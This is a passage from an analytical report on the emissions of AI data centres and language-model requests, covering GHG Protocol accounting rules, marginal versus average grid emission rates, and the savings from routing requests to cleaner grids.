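The last row follows another part of the proposal. If no residual mix is available, companies would have to count unmatched electricity as fossil power instead of using the grid average. The data centre would report more than the 30,000 tonnes that location-based accounting gives it without any purchases. It could sell its surplus midday certificates, but it would need wind, nuclear, hydro or stored solar power at night, when Linklaters expects renewable certificates to be scarcer.

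Annual matching has a serious argument in its favour. Many respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation said market-based accounting is meant to record what a company buys, so it doesn't need a physical link between the plant and the user. On this view, a simple rule brings more companies and more money into renewable energy. A solar farm on a distant, coal-heavy grid may also prevent more emissions than one beside a data centre on a clean grid. This depends on which power stations it replaces, and neither hourly matching nor deliverability measures that.

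Hourly tracking is already technically possible. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google does it with granular certificates, which record the hour of generation as well as the amount. Google has more money and expertise for this than most companies, so we can infer little from its example about the cost for others. The proposal would exempt organisations below a certain size, let companies use standard load profiles if they lack hourly data, and phase the rules in over several years. It also includes a "legacy clause" to protect existing long-term contracts.

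### Who supports the new rules

The consultation ran until the end of January 2026 and received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of them, while campaign groups and academics sent 13%. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of businesses that chose to respond.

Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis. Companies in East Asia and North America were especially negative. Campaign groups and academics split about evenly, while reporting programmes and data providers were more favourable. Data providers would presumably gain customers if companies had to account for every hour. Deliverability was more popular than hourly matching. More campaign groups, government bodies, academics and consultants supported it than opposed it, though most companies remained unconvinced.

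Opponents mostly feared that hourly matching would discourage companies from buying clean power and make accounts harder to prepare and audit. Many wanted it to be optional. Companies including Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric warned the GHG Protocol that tougher rules would slow the shift to clean energy. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), a professional association, urged the GHG Protocol not to undermine established ways of buying renewable electricity.

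Some critics thought the proposal too weak. The Clean Air Task Force and its co-signatories wanted to add a third requirement to hourly matching and deliverability, that the power come from new plants. Without that requirement, a company could buy certificates from an old nuclear or hydropower plant on its own grid, match every hour of the year and still add no clean power.

This may explain why Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". His statement is hard to reconcile with the low support for hourly matching, unless many respondents want stricter rules of a different kind.

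### Where the revision stands

The GHG Protocol's independent standards board discussed the responses on 14 July 2026. According to the minutes (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026), staff described two competing theories of how purchases reduce emissions. Under the "Three Pillars" theory, purchases lead to new clean capacity if they meet requirements on time, place and new construction. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, annual matching and wide boundaries attract more buyers, whose money speeds up the growth of renewable energy.

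The board leaned towards two separate market-based figures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims, instead of choosing one approach. In an informal poll, a large majority backed developing this idea. The board did not decide whether companies would have to report both figures or could choose. It passed the details to a technical working group, which planned to resume in September.

GHG Protocol (2026) now plans to consult on a corporate standard developed jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish it in the last quarter of 2028. The 2015 guidance applies until then, so in December 2026 a company can still match its clean power purchases to its electricity use over a whole year. The organisation advises companies that want to move ahead of the new standard to report physical emissions, market-based emissions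 and the effects of climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

Trellis reports that the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now in its new net-zero standard. But Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that large electricity users will have to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. A data centre that claims 100% renewable power on the basis of solar certificates would then have to publish its much lower hourly figure too.

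For location-based accounting, the revision would also require companies to use the most precise carbon intensity they can get free from a credible public source. In many places, this would mean a figure for a smaller region or a shorter period than a national annual average. Respondents were split on this requirement. Some wanted companies to get credit in their accounts for moving electricity use to cleaner grids or hours, but others doubted that such moves reduce real emissions by much.

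### The Antalya AI Pledge

The Turkish hosts of the COP31 climate talks published the text of their AI pledge on 27 October 2026, according to World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), and launched it with the International Telecommunication Union on 16 November. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* describes its aims as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and states that they create no new obligations.

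Signatories promise to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, "for example by" increasing the share of data centres that run on zero- and low-emission energy. The main text sets no minimum share or deadline, and it does not state whether a data centre on a coal-heavy grid could qualify by buying certificates. The other promises concern designing and buying AI responsibly, reporting its environmental impact, and supporting its use in climate work, particularly in developing countries.

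Governments can choose further commitments from an annex. For instance, they can say they intend to ask AI providers for energy data, or to "progressively require" AI infrastructure to run on low-emission power. These are voluntary too, but the second could matter a good deal if a country with many data centres wrote it into law. According to ITU (2026), signatories commit to "measurable actions", and progress will be tracked at the annual climate talks until 2030.

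The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, including nine countries, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only large economy among them, and China's Alibaba was the only big technology company. Signing remains open until COP32 at the end of 2027. Google, Microsoft and Meta did not respond to questions about it. Amazon declined to comment, but pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The purchases Amazon can count toward that target will affect how much cleaner its power supply has to become.

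## What does one more request add to a grid's emissions?

Location-based and market-based accounting both divide a grid's emissions among its electricity users. Neither measures how much emissions would fall if one data centre switched off.

On the previous section's example grid of hydropower and gas plants, emissions average 300 g/kWh, so a data centre that uses 100 GWh a year accounts for 30,000 tonnes at that rate. Without the data centre, the hydropower plants would still use all their water, and the gas plants, which emit 500 g/kWh, would generate 100 GWh less. Emissions would fall by 50,000 tonnes, or 500 g for each kilowatt-hour the data centre had used, which is the grid's marginal emission rate.

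The marginal rate, meaning the emissions added per extra unit of electricity demand, suits decisions such as where to build the next data centre or send the next request. Average carbon intensity is more useful for questions about responsibility, such as how much of America's emissions to attribute to its hyperscale data centres. *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand* (Dunkle Werner and Levinson, 2025) reports that annual averages are typically lower than short-run marginal rates. Grids use cheap wind, solar and hydropower first, so gas or coal plants usually meet extra demand.

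### A country that exports hydropower

The gap between average and marginal emissions can be very large on a clean grid that trades with a dirtier one. Suppose a country generates 100 TWh a year from hydro, nuclear and wind power, at an average of 10 g/kWh. It uses 80 TWh and sells 20 TWh to a neighbour. If a new data centre uses 1 TWh and the country's plants cannot generate more, exports fall to 19 TWh and the neighbour burns more fuel.

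| | Rate (g CO2e/kWh) | Emissions from 1 TWh (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre's share at the home average | 10 | 10,000 |
| Increase if the neighbour burns gas | 394 | 394,000 |
| Increase if the neighbour burns coal | 860 | 860,000 |

The whole increase happens abroad, so it doesn't appear in the exporting country's own emissions.

Dams often generate more when demand rises, but this can lead to more fossil generation later. *Why hydro-dominated grids can have surprisingly high marginal emissions rates* (Sinha Das and Koebrich, 2026) explains that rain and snowmelt limit how much a dam can generate in a year. If a dam releases extra water on Friday afternoon, it has less for Monday, when a fossil plant may have to run instead. The paper cites a 2022 study of Sweden and Germany by Abrell and Kosch, in which renewable power displaced a lot of hydropower in the same hour. The dams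 probably used the saved water later that week and displaced fossil power then, an effect that shows up only in weekly data.

Extra demand adds no emissions when a reservoir is full and water is flowing past the turbines unused. But the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs the federal dams in the US Pacific Northwest, recorded only one such hour in two years. WattTime, the non-profit that employs Sinha Das and Koebrich and supplies much of the marginal data in this field, puts Bonneville's marginal rate at about 540 g/kWh for most of 2025, because the plants that respond to extra demand are mostly gas plants in California.

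*Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) estimates marginal emissions of only about 90 g/kWh for the Pacific Northwest and Montana. Cote and Sun simulated the western US grid for a year but treated each hour separately, so a dam that generated more in one hour had no less water in the next. The simulated dams produced 268 TWh from 37.9 GW of capacity, or 81% of their maximum output, while US hydropower plants usually average around 40%. With so much water, the simulated dams could meet new demand far too often, so WattTime's figure is more believable.

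Using marginal rates can also strengthen the case for efficient chips on clean grids. At the average intensity of a French-style grid, replacing an H100 and its share of the server with a B200 takes 12 years to make up for the emissions from manufacturing. If the 2,450 kWh saved each year is exported and replaces gas power on a neighbouring grid, the upgrade avoids 965 kg of emissions a year and makes up for manufacturing in about 12 months.

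### An hour with too much sun

On a sunny spring day, a region's solar panels could supply 12 GW when the grid can use only 8 GW. The operator then reduces the output of some panels, which is called curtailment. A data centre that draws another 100 MW uses power that would have gone to waste, so the marginal rate is close to zero. The average rate is still about 150 g/kWh if 3 GW of gas plants keep running to be ready for the evening.

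In the WattTime data that Bernhard used, the marginal emissions rate in northern California was zero in 73–91% of midday readings in the year to July 2026. Including these hours lowers the region's mean rate for the year from about 427 to 332 g/kWh.

Dunkle Werner and Levinson describe such hours as rare in the United States as a whole. These hours have become more common in WattTime's data, partly because WattTime introduced a new model in March 2026. It now uses electricity prices to detect curtailment in 25 more western grids. It also sets the emissions rate to zero whenever it detects curtailment, whereas the old model lowered the rate according to how likely curtailment was.

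### Marginal rates in American regions

WattTime gives its rates in pounds per megawatt-hour. Multiplying by 0.4536 converts them to grams per kilowatt-hour.

| Place and period | Marginal rate (lb CO2/MWh) | Marginal rate (g CO2/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, historical range | 0–1,389 | 0–630 |
| Dallas, forecast in mid-July 2026 | 1,187–1,279 | 538–580 |
| Atlanta, historical range | 1,135–1,390 | 515–630 |
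| Pacific Northwest, most hours of 2025 | 1,200 | 544 |
| Northern California, mean for the year to July 2026 | 732 | 332 |

The marginal emissions rate has almost the same maximum in Dallas and Atlanta, because fossil plants respond to extra demand in both places. Dallas's rate can fall to zero when Texas has more wind and solar power than it can use, while Atlanta's never falls below 515 g. During Bernhard's test in July 2026, hot weather and weak wind kept Dallas's rate near the top of its range. Atlanta's rate was up to about 80 g higher in the afternoon, but Dallas's was higher overnight.

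Grids with very different average emissions can have similar marginal rates. The Pacific Northwest has a far lower average than Texas because it gets much more of its electricity from hydropower. But its usual marginal rate of 544 g is only about 4% below the 568 g that Bernhard recorded in Dallas at one point in July. At those rates, moving a request from Dallas to the Pacific Northwest would save much less than a typical upgrade from an H100 to a B200, which cuts energy use by about a third.

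The ranking of regions can also reverse when they are compared by marginal instead of average emissions. The Pacific Northwest has a lower average rate than California, but northern California's mean marginal rate is about 40% lower than the Northwest's. This comparison is rough, since the Northwest's figure may come from WattTime's older model, which gave a rate of zero for fewer hours.

Other gaps between grids are wider for added emissions than for average intensity. WattTime's *The emissions risks of AI data center buildout* estimates that a 100 MW data centre running constantly would add 309,000 tonnes of emissions a year in northern California, 33% less than in Virginia. That is about 350 g/kWh in California and 530 g/kWh in Virginia, a ratio of 1.5. The average intensities are about 260 g/kWh for California's grid and 330 g/kWh for Virginia's, a ratio of about 1.3.

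### Existing plants and future plants

All these figures are short-run marginal rates. They measure the emissions from existing power stations changing their output when demand changes. They suit a company choosing between two existing data centres for a request this afternoon. A new data centre will draw power for decades, and power companies will build new plants or keep old ones open because of it. Long-run marginal rates also include the effect of these changes to the grid.

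Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, tested how well each type of rate predicts the emissions from new demand. They used a computer model of the US grid that projects which plants companies will build, close and run. They ran it without extra demand, then with 31 daily patterns of extra demand starting in 2024, and compared the emissions over 20 years. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each rate.

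| Rate | Error using the grid of 2024 (g CO2/kWh) | Error using the 20-year projection (g CO2/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run marginal | 476 | 376 |
| Average | 201 | 174 |
| Long-run marginal | not applicable | 131 |

For demand spread over all hours, like a data centre's, the short-run rate was 756 g/kWh and the long-run rate was 392 g/kWh. The short-run rate was too high because it was calculated as if coal and gas plants would supply nearly all the extra electricity. In the model, the new demand also led companies to build wind and solar plants. Extra demand in the daytime brought more solar power, while extra demand at night led to little new construction.

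The average rate was more accurate than the short-run rate mostly by luck. Using it meant assuming that nuclear and hydropower would supply part of the new demand, which they didn't, and underestimating new wind and solar power. These two errors roughly cancelled out, but they might not in another country or decade.

The test is biased towards the long-run rate because the same model produced both the rate and the results it was supposed to predict. It is still good evidence that ignoring construction can cause large errors, but it only weakly supports using 392 g/kWh for a real data centre. Gagnon and Cole acknowledge that they tested only one possible future and assumed that planners anticipated the demand. For unexpected demand, they suggest using the short-run rate until the grid has had time to adapt, and the long-run rate after that. If the grid took three of 20 years to adapt, the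 blended rate would be about 447 g/kWh.

They suggest long-run rates for changes that last at least five years, though they knew of no study on where that threshold should be. A decision that a company repeats every day, such as sending its night-time requests to another region, may also affect what gets built.

New demand doesn't always bring cleaner plants. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) argues that power companies are building fossil plants and keeping old ones open because they expect AI to need the electricity. The paper doesn't estimate the size of this effect. Gas plants on data centre sites are a clear example of it. When a company builds a plant only to supply its own data centre, the long-run marginal rate is the plant's own emissions rate.

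Forecasts of AI's emissions often leave out such effects. In *Data Centers Carbon Emissions at Crossroads*, Maji, Hanafy and colleagues project that emissions from US data centres could grow up to 4.1-fold by 2030. They multiply electricity use by average carbon intensity and don't consider that the new demand could make the grid dirtier.

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, apply marginal rates from 2023 to every data centre planned up to 2030. They attribute about 97% of the growth in emissions to the amount of new capacity and 3% to changes in location, and conclude that policies on location would achieve little. But the 3% reflects where companies plan to build, not how much they could cut emissions by choosing better places. These marginal rates also don't suit such a large change. If companies built everything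 they have announced, data centres would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, about half as much electricity as the whole country uses now.

Researchers can also use long-run rates to test whether clean power purchases reduce emissions. Dunkle Werner and Levinson considered purchases that meet the "Three Pillars" conditions on time, place and new construction. Many of the qualifying plants are already planned, so claiming their output doesn't stop the buyer's demand from causing emissions elsewhere. The long-run emissions from that demand are only 5–31% lower than without the three conditions. Strict conditions could still help if buyers want more clean power than the planned plants can supply, because developers would then have a reason to build more.

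### Objections to marginal rates

Wiesner and Kao (2025) object in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* that nobody can observe a marginal rate. Meters record how much each power station generates, but not what it would have generated without a particular data centre. WattTime accepts this and estimates the rates statistically. Its *Marginal Emissions Methodology* uses the hourly output and emissions of every major fossil plant in the United States to find the plants whose output rose or fell when demand changed in a given place.

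Corradi's *From power markets to reality* (2025) adds that often no single plant responds to extra demand. A data centre's electricity suppliers usually expect its demand and buy power in advance, partly on daily markets and partly through long-term contracts. Corradi also notes that charging one phone is too small a change to affect any power station. The same is true of a single prompt, but about four million prompts an hour, at 0.24 Wh each, draw 1 MW. The marginal rate is useful as the average effect of many such small changes.

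Estimates of the marginal rate can also differ widely. Corradi compared four sources for PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, at 10 a.m. on 5 January 2024, and their estimates ranged from −1,000 to 600 g/kWh (Corradi writes "per MWh", which is probably a slip). A negative rate means that using more electricity would lower emissions, which is possible when power lines are congested. Still, the four estimates can't all be right. Corradi works for Electricity Maps, which sells data on average intensity and stopped offering marginal data in 2024. The company therefore has a commercial interest in this dispute, as does WattTime on the other side.

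Even with a correct rate, a company doesn't know how much electricity it can use before the rate changes. In the solar example, 4 GW was going to waste. One company could safely move 100 MW of computing there, but if several companies followed the same signal and moved 5 GW, fossil plants would have to supply the last gigawatt. Wiesner and Kao therefore want grid operators to publish the amount of surplus power, as California already does every hour.

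That would be useful, but it can't replace marginal rates, because it doesn't help a company choose between regions when none has a surplus. Wiesner and Kao also claim that marginal rates miss surplus power from coal plants that can't slow down quickly, but this is a fault in how some providers estimate the rate. If a coal plant is already producing electricity nobody needs, using it adds no emissions, so the correct marginal rate is zero.

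### Why marginal rates don't add up

If every user multiplies its electricity use by the marginal rate, the total can be much larger than what the power stations emit. On the example grid with hydropower and gas, users would report 500,000 tonnes for their 1,000 GWh, when actual emissions are 300,000 tonnes. In Cote and Sun's simulation, users' emissions calculated this way came to 419.1 million tonnes, more than three times the 125.9 million that the power stations emitted.

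The accounts can balance if power stations have them too. Cote and Sun use an existing method that gives each power station this account:

*power station's account = (its own emission rate − marginal rate) × electricity generated*

On the example grid, the gas plants emit at the marginal rate, so their account is zero. The hydropower plants' account is (0 − 500 g/kWh) × 400 GWh, or −200,000 tonnes, which brings the total back to 300,000 tonnes. Real grids also need accounts for congested power lines. In the simulation, the accounts for power stations and for lines were each −146.6 million tonnes, which reduced the total to exactly 125.9 million tonnes.

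A company that reports only its own electricity use can't balance its account in this way. Averages are therefore better for annual reports, where all users' figures should add up to the real total and auditors must be able to check them.

### What defenders of marginal rates reply

Defenders of marginal rates mostly argue that averages are the wrong measure for deciding where or when to use electricity. *CATS* (2026), which describes a tool for scheduling data centre work, points out that an average includes plants whose output won't change in response to the decision. Resources' *Improving public data on the carbon intensity of the US electric grid* also recommends marginal rates for short-term operating decisions. Wiesner and Kao don't defend averages either, and they see "a clear need" for better marginal metrics.

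WattTime says it tests each of its models and leads an outside group that is working on better tests. Cote and Sun checked their own rates in their simulation by adding 200 MW of demand at 1,000 randomly chosen places and hours. Emissions rose by 14% more than they had predicted from the rates, a fairly small error for a load the size of a large data centre. Because the test was simulated, it can't show whether the rates are right for the real grid.

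Marginal rates are hard to measure, which is a good reason to give a range, but that doesn't make averages a better guide to decisions. In the example of the hydropower exporter, the average of 10 g/kWh is easy to verify but understates the effect of the new data centre by a factor of about 40.

### From a kilowatt-hour to a request

A request that uses 0.24 Wh adds about 0.18 g of emissions at Gagnon and Cole's short-run rate for round-the-clock demand and 0.09 g at their long-run rate. The long-run figure is close to the 0.083 g that Google's location-based average gives for the electricity used by its median prompt.

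Even the 0.24 Wh is probably too high for a single extra request, because some of that electricity keeps machines running whether or not the request arrives. The request also adds no manufacturing emissions, because the machines have already been made. But if traffic grows permanently, the company has to buy and power more machines, so the full energy per request, the manufacturing emissions and the long-run rate all apply.

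### Marginal figures for Sweden

On 21 October 2026, Berget AI promised to add marginal estimates to its calculator in November, covering both the use of existing plants and the building of new ones. The estimates do not seem to have appeared by early December.

A typical request to Kimi K3 in Sweden uses about 4.6 Wh, including cooling. If gas plants abroad replace the electricity Sweden would otherwise have exported, emitting 394 g/kWh, the request adds roughly 1.8 g from electricity. Including 0.34 g from manufacturing, the total is about 2.2 g, nearly six times Berget AI's published 0.38 g.

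The same request in Texas would emit about 4.4 g at the Dallas rate of 568 g/kWh, or 3.3 g with a more realistic PUE of 1.3. A request in Texas would then emit 1.5 to 2 times as much as one in Sweden, instead of 8.5 times. Sweden's advantage could be larger in the long run if new demand there leads companies to build more wind or nuclear power.

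## How much can be saved by sending requests to cleaner grids?

A company that runs the same model in several data centres can choose where to answer each request. Carbon-aware routing bases that choice partly on the emissions from each site's electricity. It needs no new chips and gives the user the same answer, so it seems an inexpensive way to cut emissions by using cleaner grids.

### How a router picks a site

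Large AI services already have routers, programs that spread requests over the available machines. Bernhard and Yardimci added a carbon term to the router that their company, Solyx AI, sells. This router works in four steps.

1. The router lists the sites that run the model and gives each one a weight, which is higher when the site has a short queue and free capacity.
2. It gets WattTime's forecast of the marginal emission rate in each site's region, updated every five minutes, and converts it to a carbon score between 0 (cleanest) and 1.
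3. It multiplies each site's weight by (1 − *w* × carbon score). The operator sets *w* between 0 and 1, and at 0 the router ignores carbon.
4. After the request has run, the operator estimates its energy use and multiplies it by WattTime's historical rate for those five minutes. This settlement keeps forecast errors out of the reported emissions.

Suppose two sites have equal weights and carbon scores of 0.4 and 0.8, and the router divides requests in proportion to the adjusted weights. When *w* is 1, the cleaner site gets 75% of the requests. If its queue then grows enough to halve its original weight, its share drops to 60%.

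The carbon score has to come from a region's actual emission rate. WattTime also publishes a free index that ranks a region's current rate against its own forecast for the next 24 hours. Bernhard and Yardimci first used this index in a short test between Dallas and Atlanta, and the router tended to favour Atlanta because Dallas's rate was high for Dallas, even though it was still lower than Atlanta's. The router also treated regions with missing data as perfectly clean, so Bernhard and Yardimci now recommend ignoring carbon whenever a region's data are missing.

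### A live test between Arizona and Virginia

Bernhard and Yardimci ran Llama 3.1 8B for 48 hours on two A100 GPUs, one in Arizona and one in Virginia. They sent about 1.96 million synthetic requests, divided randomly among five routing policies. With *w* set to 1, the estimated emissions from the GPUs' electricity were 1.45% lower than with the ordinary router. The 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of requests finished, rose by 11.7%, from 18.7 to 20.9 seconds.

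The saving was small partly because few requests moved. The ordinary router already sent 56% of its requests to Arizona, and the strongest carbon setting raised that to 63%. If a request used the same energy at both sites, these figures imply that Arizona's marginal rate was about 19% below Virginia's. Sending every request to Arizona would then have cut emissions by about 9%, so no routing policy could have saved much between these two grids over those two days.

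The latency figure is less reliable than it looks. All five policies shared the same two GPUs, so when one policy sent many requests to the Arizona machine, requests under the other policies slowed down too. Bernhard and Yardimci also overloaded the machines on purpose. The test handled millions of requests but covered only two days of weather. They present it as evidence that the method works, since the router sent out every request without an error, and they warn against reading the 1.45% as a typical saving.

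*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports another live demonstration, in which engineers moved inference between two working data centres when the grid needed relief. The test responded to a power shortage and didn't aim to cut carbon, but it also shows that moving live requests is technically possible.

### A year of data from 19 regions

Bernhard and Yardimci estimated the potential saving by simulating a year of requests across 19 US regions, using WattTime's hourly rates from July 2025 to July 2026. The gentle policy in the table weights sites much as the live router did. The aggressive policy fills the cleanest region until it has half of all requests, then moves to the next cleanest.

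| Policy | Rate in hours of surplus renewable power | Reduction compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Zero | 23% |
| Aggressive | Zero | 51% |
| Aggressive | The region's median rate in other hours | 34% |

Even the gentle policy saves about 16 times as much as the live test did. The simulation can send requests to 19 regions instead of two, and it includes spring, when solar power often exceeds demand and the aggressive policy saves 64%. Its baseline is an even split of requests, while the baseline in the live test was a router that already favoured Arizona. The simulated router also uses the true emission rate for every hour, whereas a real one has only a forecast.

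Counting surplus power as zero-emission accounts for 17 percentage points of the aggressive policy's saving. This is correct only while a region has enough surplus power for the new requests. The simulation doesn't check this, although it can send half of the company's requests to one region at once.

The assumption about capacity is even more generous. If requests were split evenly, each of the 19 regions would handle 5.3% of them, so a region that takes half handles 9.5 times its usual load. Under the aggressive policy, the two cleanest regions can answer every request in a given hour while accelerators in the other 17 are idle. If every region has room for half of the requests, the company needs 9.5 times as much hardware as the requests require.

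Buying that hardware would cancel the benefit. Google's median prompt accounts for 0.010 g of emissions from manufacturing and other non-electricity sources, so another 8.5 sets of hardware could add up to 0.085 g. At a marginal rate of 500 g/kWh, generating the prompt's electricity emits 0.12 g, and halving that saves 0.06 g. Sending requests to the cleanest grid each hour therefore makes sense only with spare machines that the company would have anyway.

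A simpler policy sends requests to the same regions all year, chosen by their annual average marginal emissions rates. In the simulation, this fixed allocation cuts emissions by 31.6%, and choosing again every hour adds 22.4 percentage points, for a total of 54.0%. Nearly 60% of that saving comes from the fixed allocation, which requires neither live carbon data nor spare machines in 19 regions. The total falls to 51% because some conversations stay where they started.

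Solyx AI has applied for patents on its routing method and benefits from a large estimate, but Bernhard and Yardimci describe the 51% as an upper bound and the 23% as the more cautious figure. Even the 23% assumes perfect foresight and zero emissions in surplus hours, so a real company should probably expect to save less.

### How much room clean sites have

Earlier research found that capacity limits the savings. In *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (2023), Sukprasert and colleagues used average carbon intensities from 2020 to 2022 to estimate the effect of moving cloud computing between regions. Emissions would fall by 96% if clean regions had unlimited capacity, but by only 52% if half of the capacity were idle, because the clean regions would fill up.

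Sukprasert and colleagues also found that moving a job repeatedly to follow the cleanest grid saved less than 10 g/kWh more than moving it once. They used average carbon intensity, so their result is compatible with the 22.4 points from hourly routing, which were calculated with marginal rates. On average intensity, regions with a lot of hydro or nuclear power are clean at almost any hour, so the best choice rarely changes. Marginal rates can drop to zero when a sunny region has surplus power and return to several hundred g/kWh in the evening.

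Choosing a grid hour by hour can also matter when emissions are calculated from average carbon intensities, if a company has no site on a very clean grid. *Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the grids of Austria, Belgium, Great Britain and California at five-minute intervals in 2025. Each was the cleanest of the four between 13% and 32% of the time.

A later simulation by some of the same researchers found that peak demand at the cleanest sites could rise to eight times its normal level when many customers follow the same signal (Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues, *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*). Data centres typically run at 40–60% utilisation, according to the paper. A site at 50% could take at most twice its usual load. Cloud providers may step in before demand gets that high, since their own rules can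 prevent all jobs from going to one region (*A User-centric Kubernetes-based Architecture for Green Cloud Computing*, 2025).

These studies cover computing in general and leave out how language models process requests in batches. In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) used measurements of A100 GPUs to build a simulator that includes batches, queues and network delays. They judged each policy by its emissions and how often it missed standard targets for response time.

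A simple policy that strongly favoured the greenest site missed the targets for up to 55% of requests. The best policy cut emissions by up to 60% compared with sending requests to each site in turn, and missed the targets for 3% of requests on average. It assigns requests in groups and counts the fixed energy of running a batch once per site, which discourages spreading requests thinly over many sites, where each accelerator would run nearly empty and use far more energy per token.

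The savings shrank as the system got busier, which fits the finding by Sukprasert and colleagues. The 60% figure is the best result, though, and it came from a simulation. Real hardware shortages can be more severe than simulated ones. During their test period, Bernhard and Yardimci could not get an H100 in any Californian region with frequent solar surpluses, so they couldn't test the kind of place where routing should save the most.

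### Do forecasts spoil the savings?

The savings from delaying work until a cleaner hour depend heavily on good forecasts. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) reports that, in simulations of 158 regions, a practical delay policy cut operational emissions by only 0.7–2.9% on average for three sets of jobs, compared with up to 40% in earlier work. The paper attributes the difference to the earlier policies' reliance on knowledge that real systems don't have.

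Choosing a place seems to be less sensitive to forecast errors than choosing a time. *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land-Use Footprints of Cloud Workloads* (Attenni, Moawad and colleagues, 2025) simulated moving jobs between Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions. Most of the savings came from changing the place, with a small further gain from changing the time. The savings held up when the grid forecasts contained errors, which makes sense because a forecast can be wrong by 50 g/kWh and still correctly show that a clean grid is cleaner than a coal-heavy one.

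Grid data can still arrive too late for a router that reacts to short surpluses. *GAR* (2026), which describes a carbon-aware router for language models, warns that public data may lag by several hours.

*GreenDirector* (2026) describes software that sends scientific computing jobs to greener computing centres in Europe. In a simulation of 133,631 past jobs, it cut emissions by 42.8%. Researchers also used it in a preliminary deployment for the KM3NeT community, where carbon efficiency improved by 49.5%. These jobs can wait in a queue, so the result is probably a poor guide to the savings possible for a chatbot whose users expect an immediate answer.

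### Distance and borders

Sending a request to a distant data centre adds network delay. Hanafy and colleagues tested this with a client in Nevada and a small web service in ten Google regions in North America, using carbon intensities from 2020 to 2022. Allowing 10 more milliseconds let the client use the Los Angeles region and cut emissions by 45%. When 70 milliseconds were allowed, requests usually went to Ontario or Quebec, and emissions fell by 94%.

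They then simulated clients across the United States and Europe.

| Clients | Allowed destinations | Maximum reduction | Added network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 43% | 32 ms |
| Europe | Europe | 63% | 17 ms |
| Either | Anywhere | Nearly 100% | Depends on the distance to Canada |

The extra travel time hardly matters for a chatbot. Sending a request across the United States or Europe adds less time than a model takes to write one token, if it writes one every 50 milliseconds. Queues are a bigger problem. In the live test between Arizona and Virginia, carbon-aware routing added more than two seconds to the 95th-percentile latency, far more than the distance alone could explain.

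Borders limit the savings much more than distance does in these results. Privacy laws or contracts can require a hospital or government office to keep its data in one jurisdiction, so it can't send its requests to Quebec for cleaner electricity. Keeping American requests in the United States reduces the maximum saving from nearly 100% to 43%.

The near-100% figure is based on average carbon intensities, so it greatly overstates the benefit if Canadian hydropower would otherwise have replaced fossil power elsewhere. Keeping requests within national borders therefore probably adds less to real emissions than the table suggests, but it still rules out many of the cleanest sites.

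### Conversations lose their cache when they move

The cached results of a conversation's earlier turns stay on the machines that served them, so if the next request goes to another region, the accelerators there have to process the whole history again.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how sending requests to cleaner grids affects carbon emissions, using 2,000 real conversations and an energy profile for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100.

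| Conversation history (tokens) | Median increase in a request's emissions without the cache |
|---|---|
| 2,000–4,000 | 126% |
| 4,000–8,000 | 231% |
| More than 8,000 | 632% |

About 40% of requests had a history of at least 4,000 tokens. Moving a request cuts emissions only if:

*intensity of new region ÷ intensity of old region < energy with cache ÷ energy without cache*

Zhang and colleagues calculate that moving a request with a history of 4,000 tokens reduces its emissions only if the new region is at least 68% cleaner. The median gap between their four regions was a factor of 2.25, or 56% cleaner, so moving the request at that gap would raise its emissions.

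A new router accounts for the computation needed to reprocess the history after a conversation moves to another region, and sometimes keeps a conversation in place when it would probably move back at the next turn. In simulations, its emissions were 16% lower on average than those of an existing carbon-aware router, and 23% lower for conversations of more than 30 turns. On one set of conversations, both routers sent about 57% of requests to the cleanest region, but the new router recomputed 9.4% of the history tokens, compared with 27.7% for the other.

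Coding agents have far longer histories, which are mostly cached. With Simon Couch's energy values, losing the cache would make the median Copilot request use 5.6 times as much energy, so the new region's grid would have to be 82% cleaner to justify moving that single request.

Moving once and staying is much easier to justify. If the agent makes 50 similar requests after the move, it rebuilds the cache only for the first, and the new region has to be only about 8% cleaner for the move to reduce emissions. A company can avoid even that one rebuild by choosing the region before the task begins. The replay by Bernhard and Yardimci kept 40% of the load in the region where each conversation started, but did not account for rebuilding caches for the rest.

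### Cooling can offset a cleaner grid

A sunny region may have clean electricity at midday but also need more of it for cooling. The live test measured only the GPUs, so its figures leave out cooling. Suppose the Arizona building had a PUE of 1.4 and the Virginia building had a PUE of 1.1. Arizona's electricity was about 19% cleaner in that test, but each request would use 27% more electricity there, so sending requests to Arizona would slightly increase emissions.

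A router can avoid this mistake by multiplying each region's emission rate by the building's current PUE instead of an annual average.

### Less carbon can mean more water

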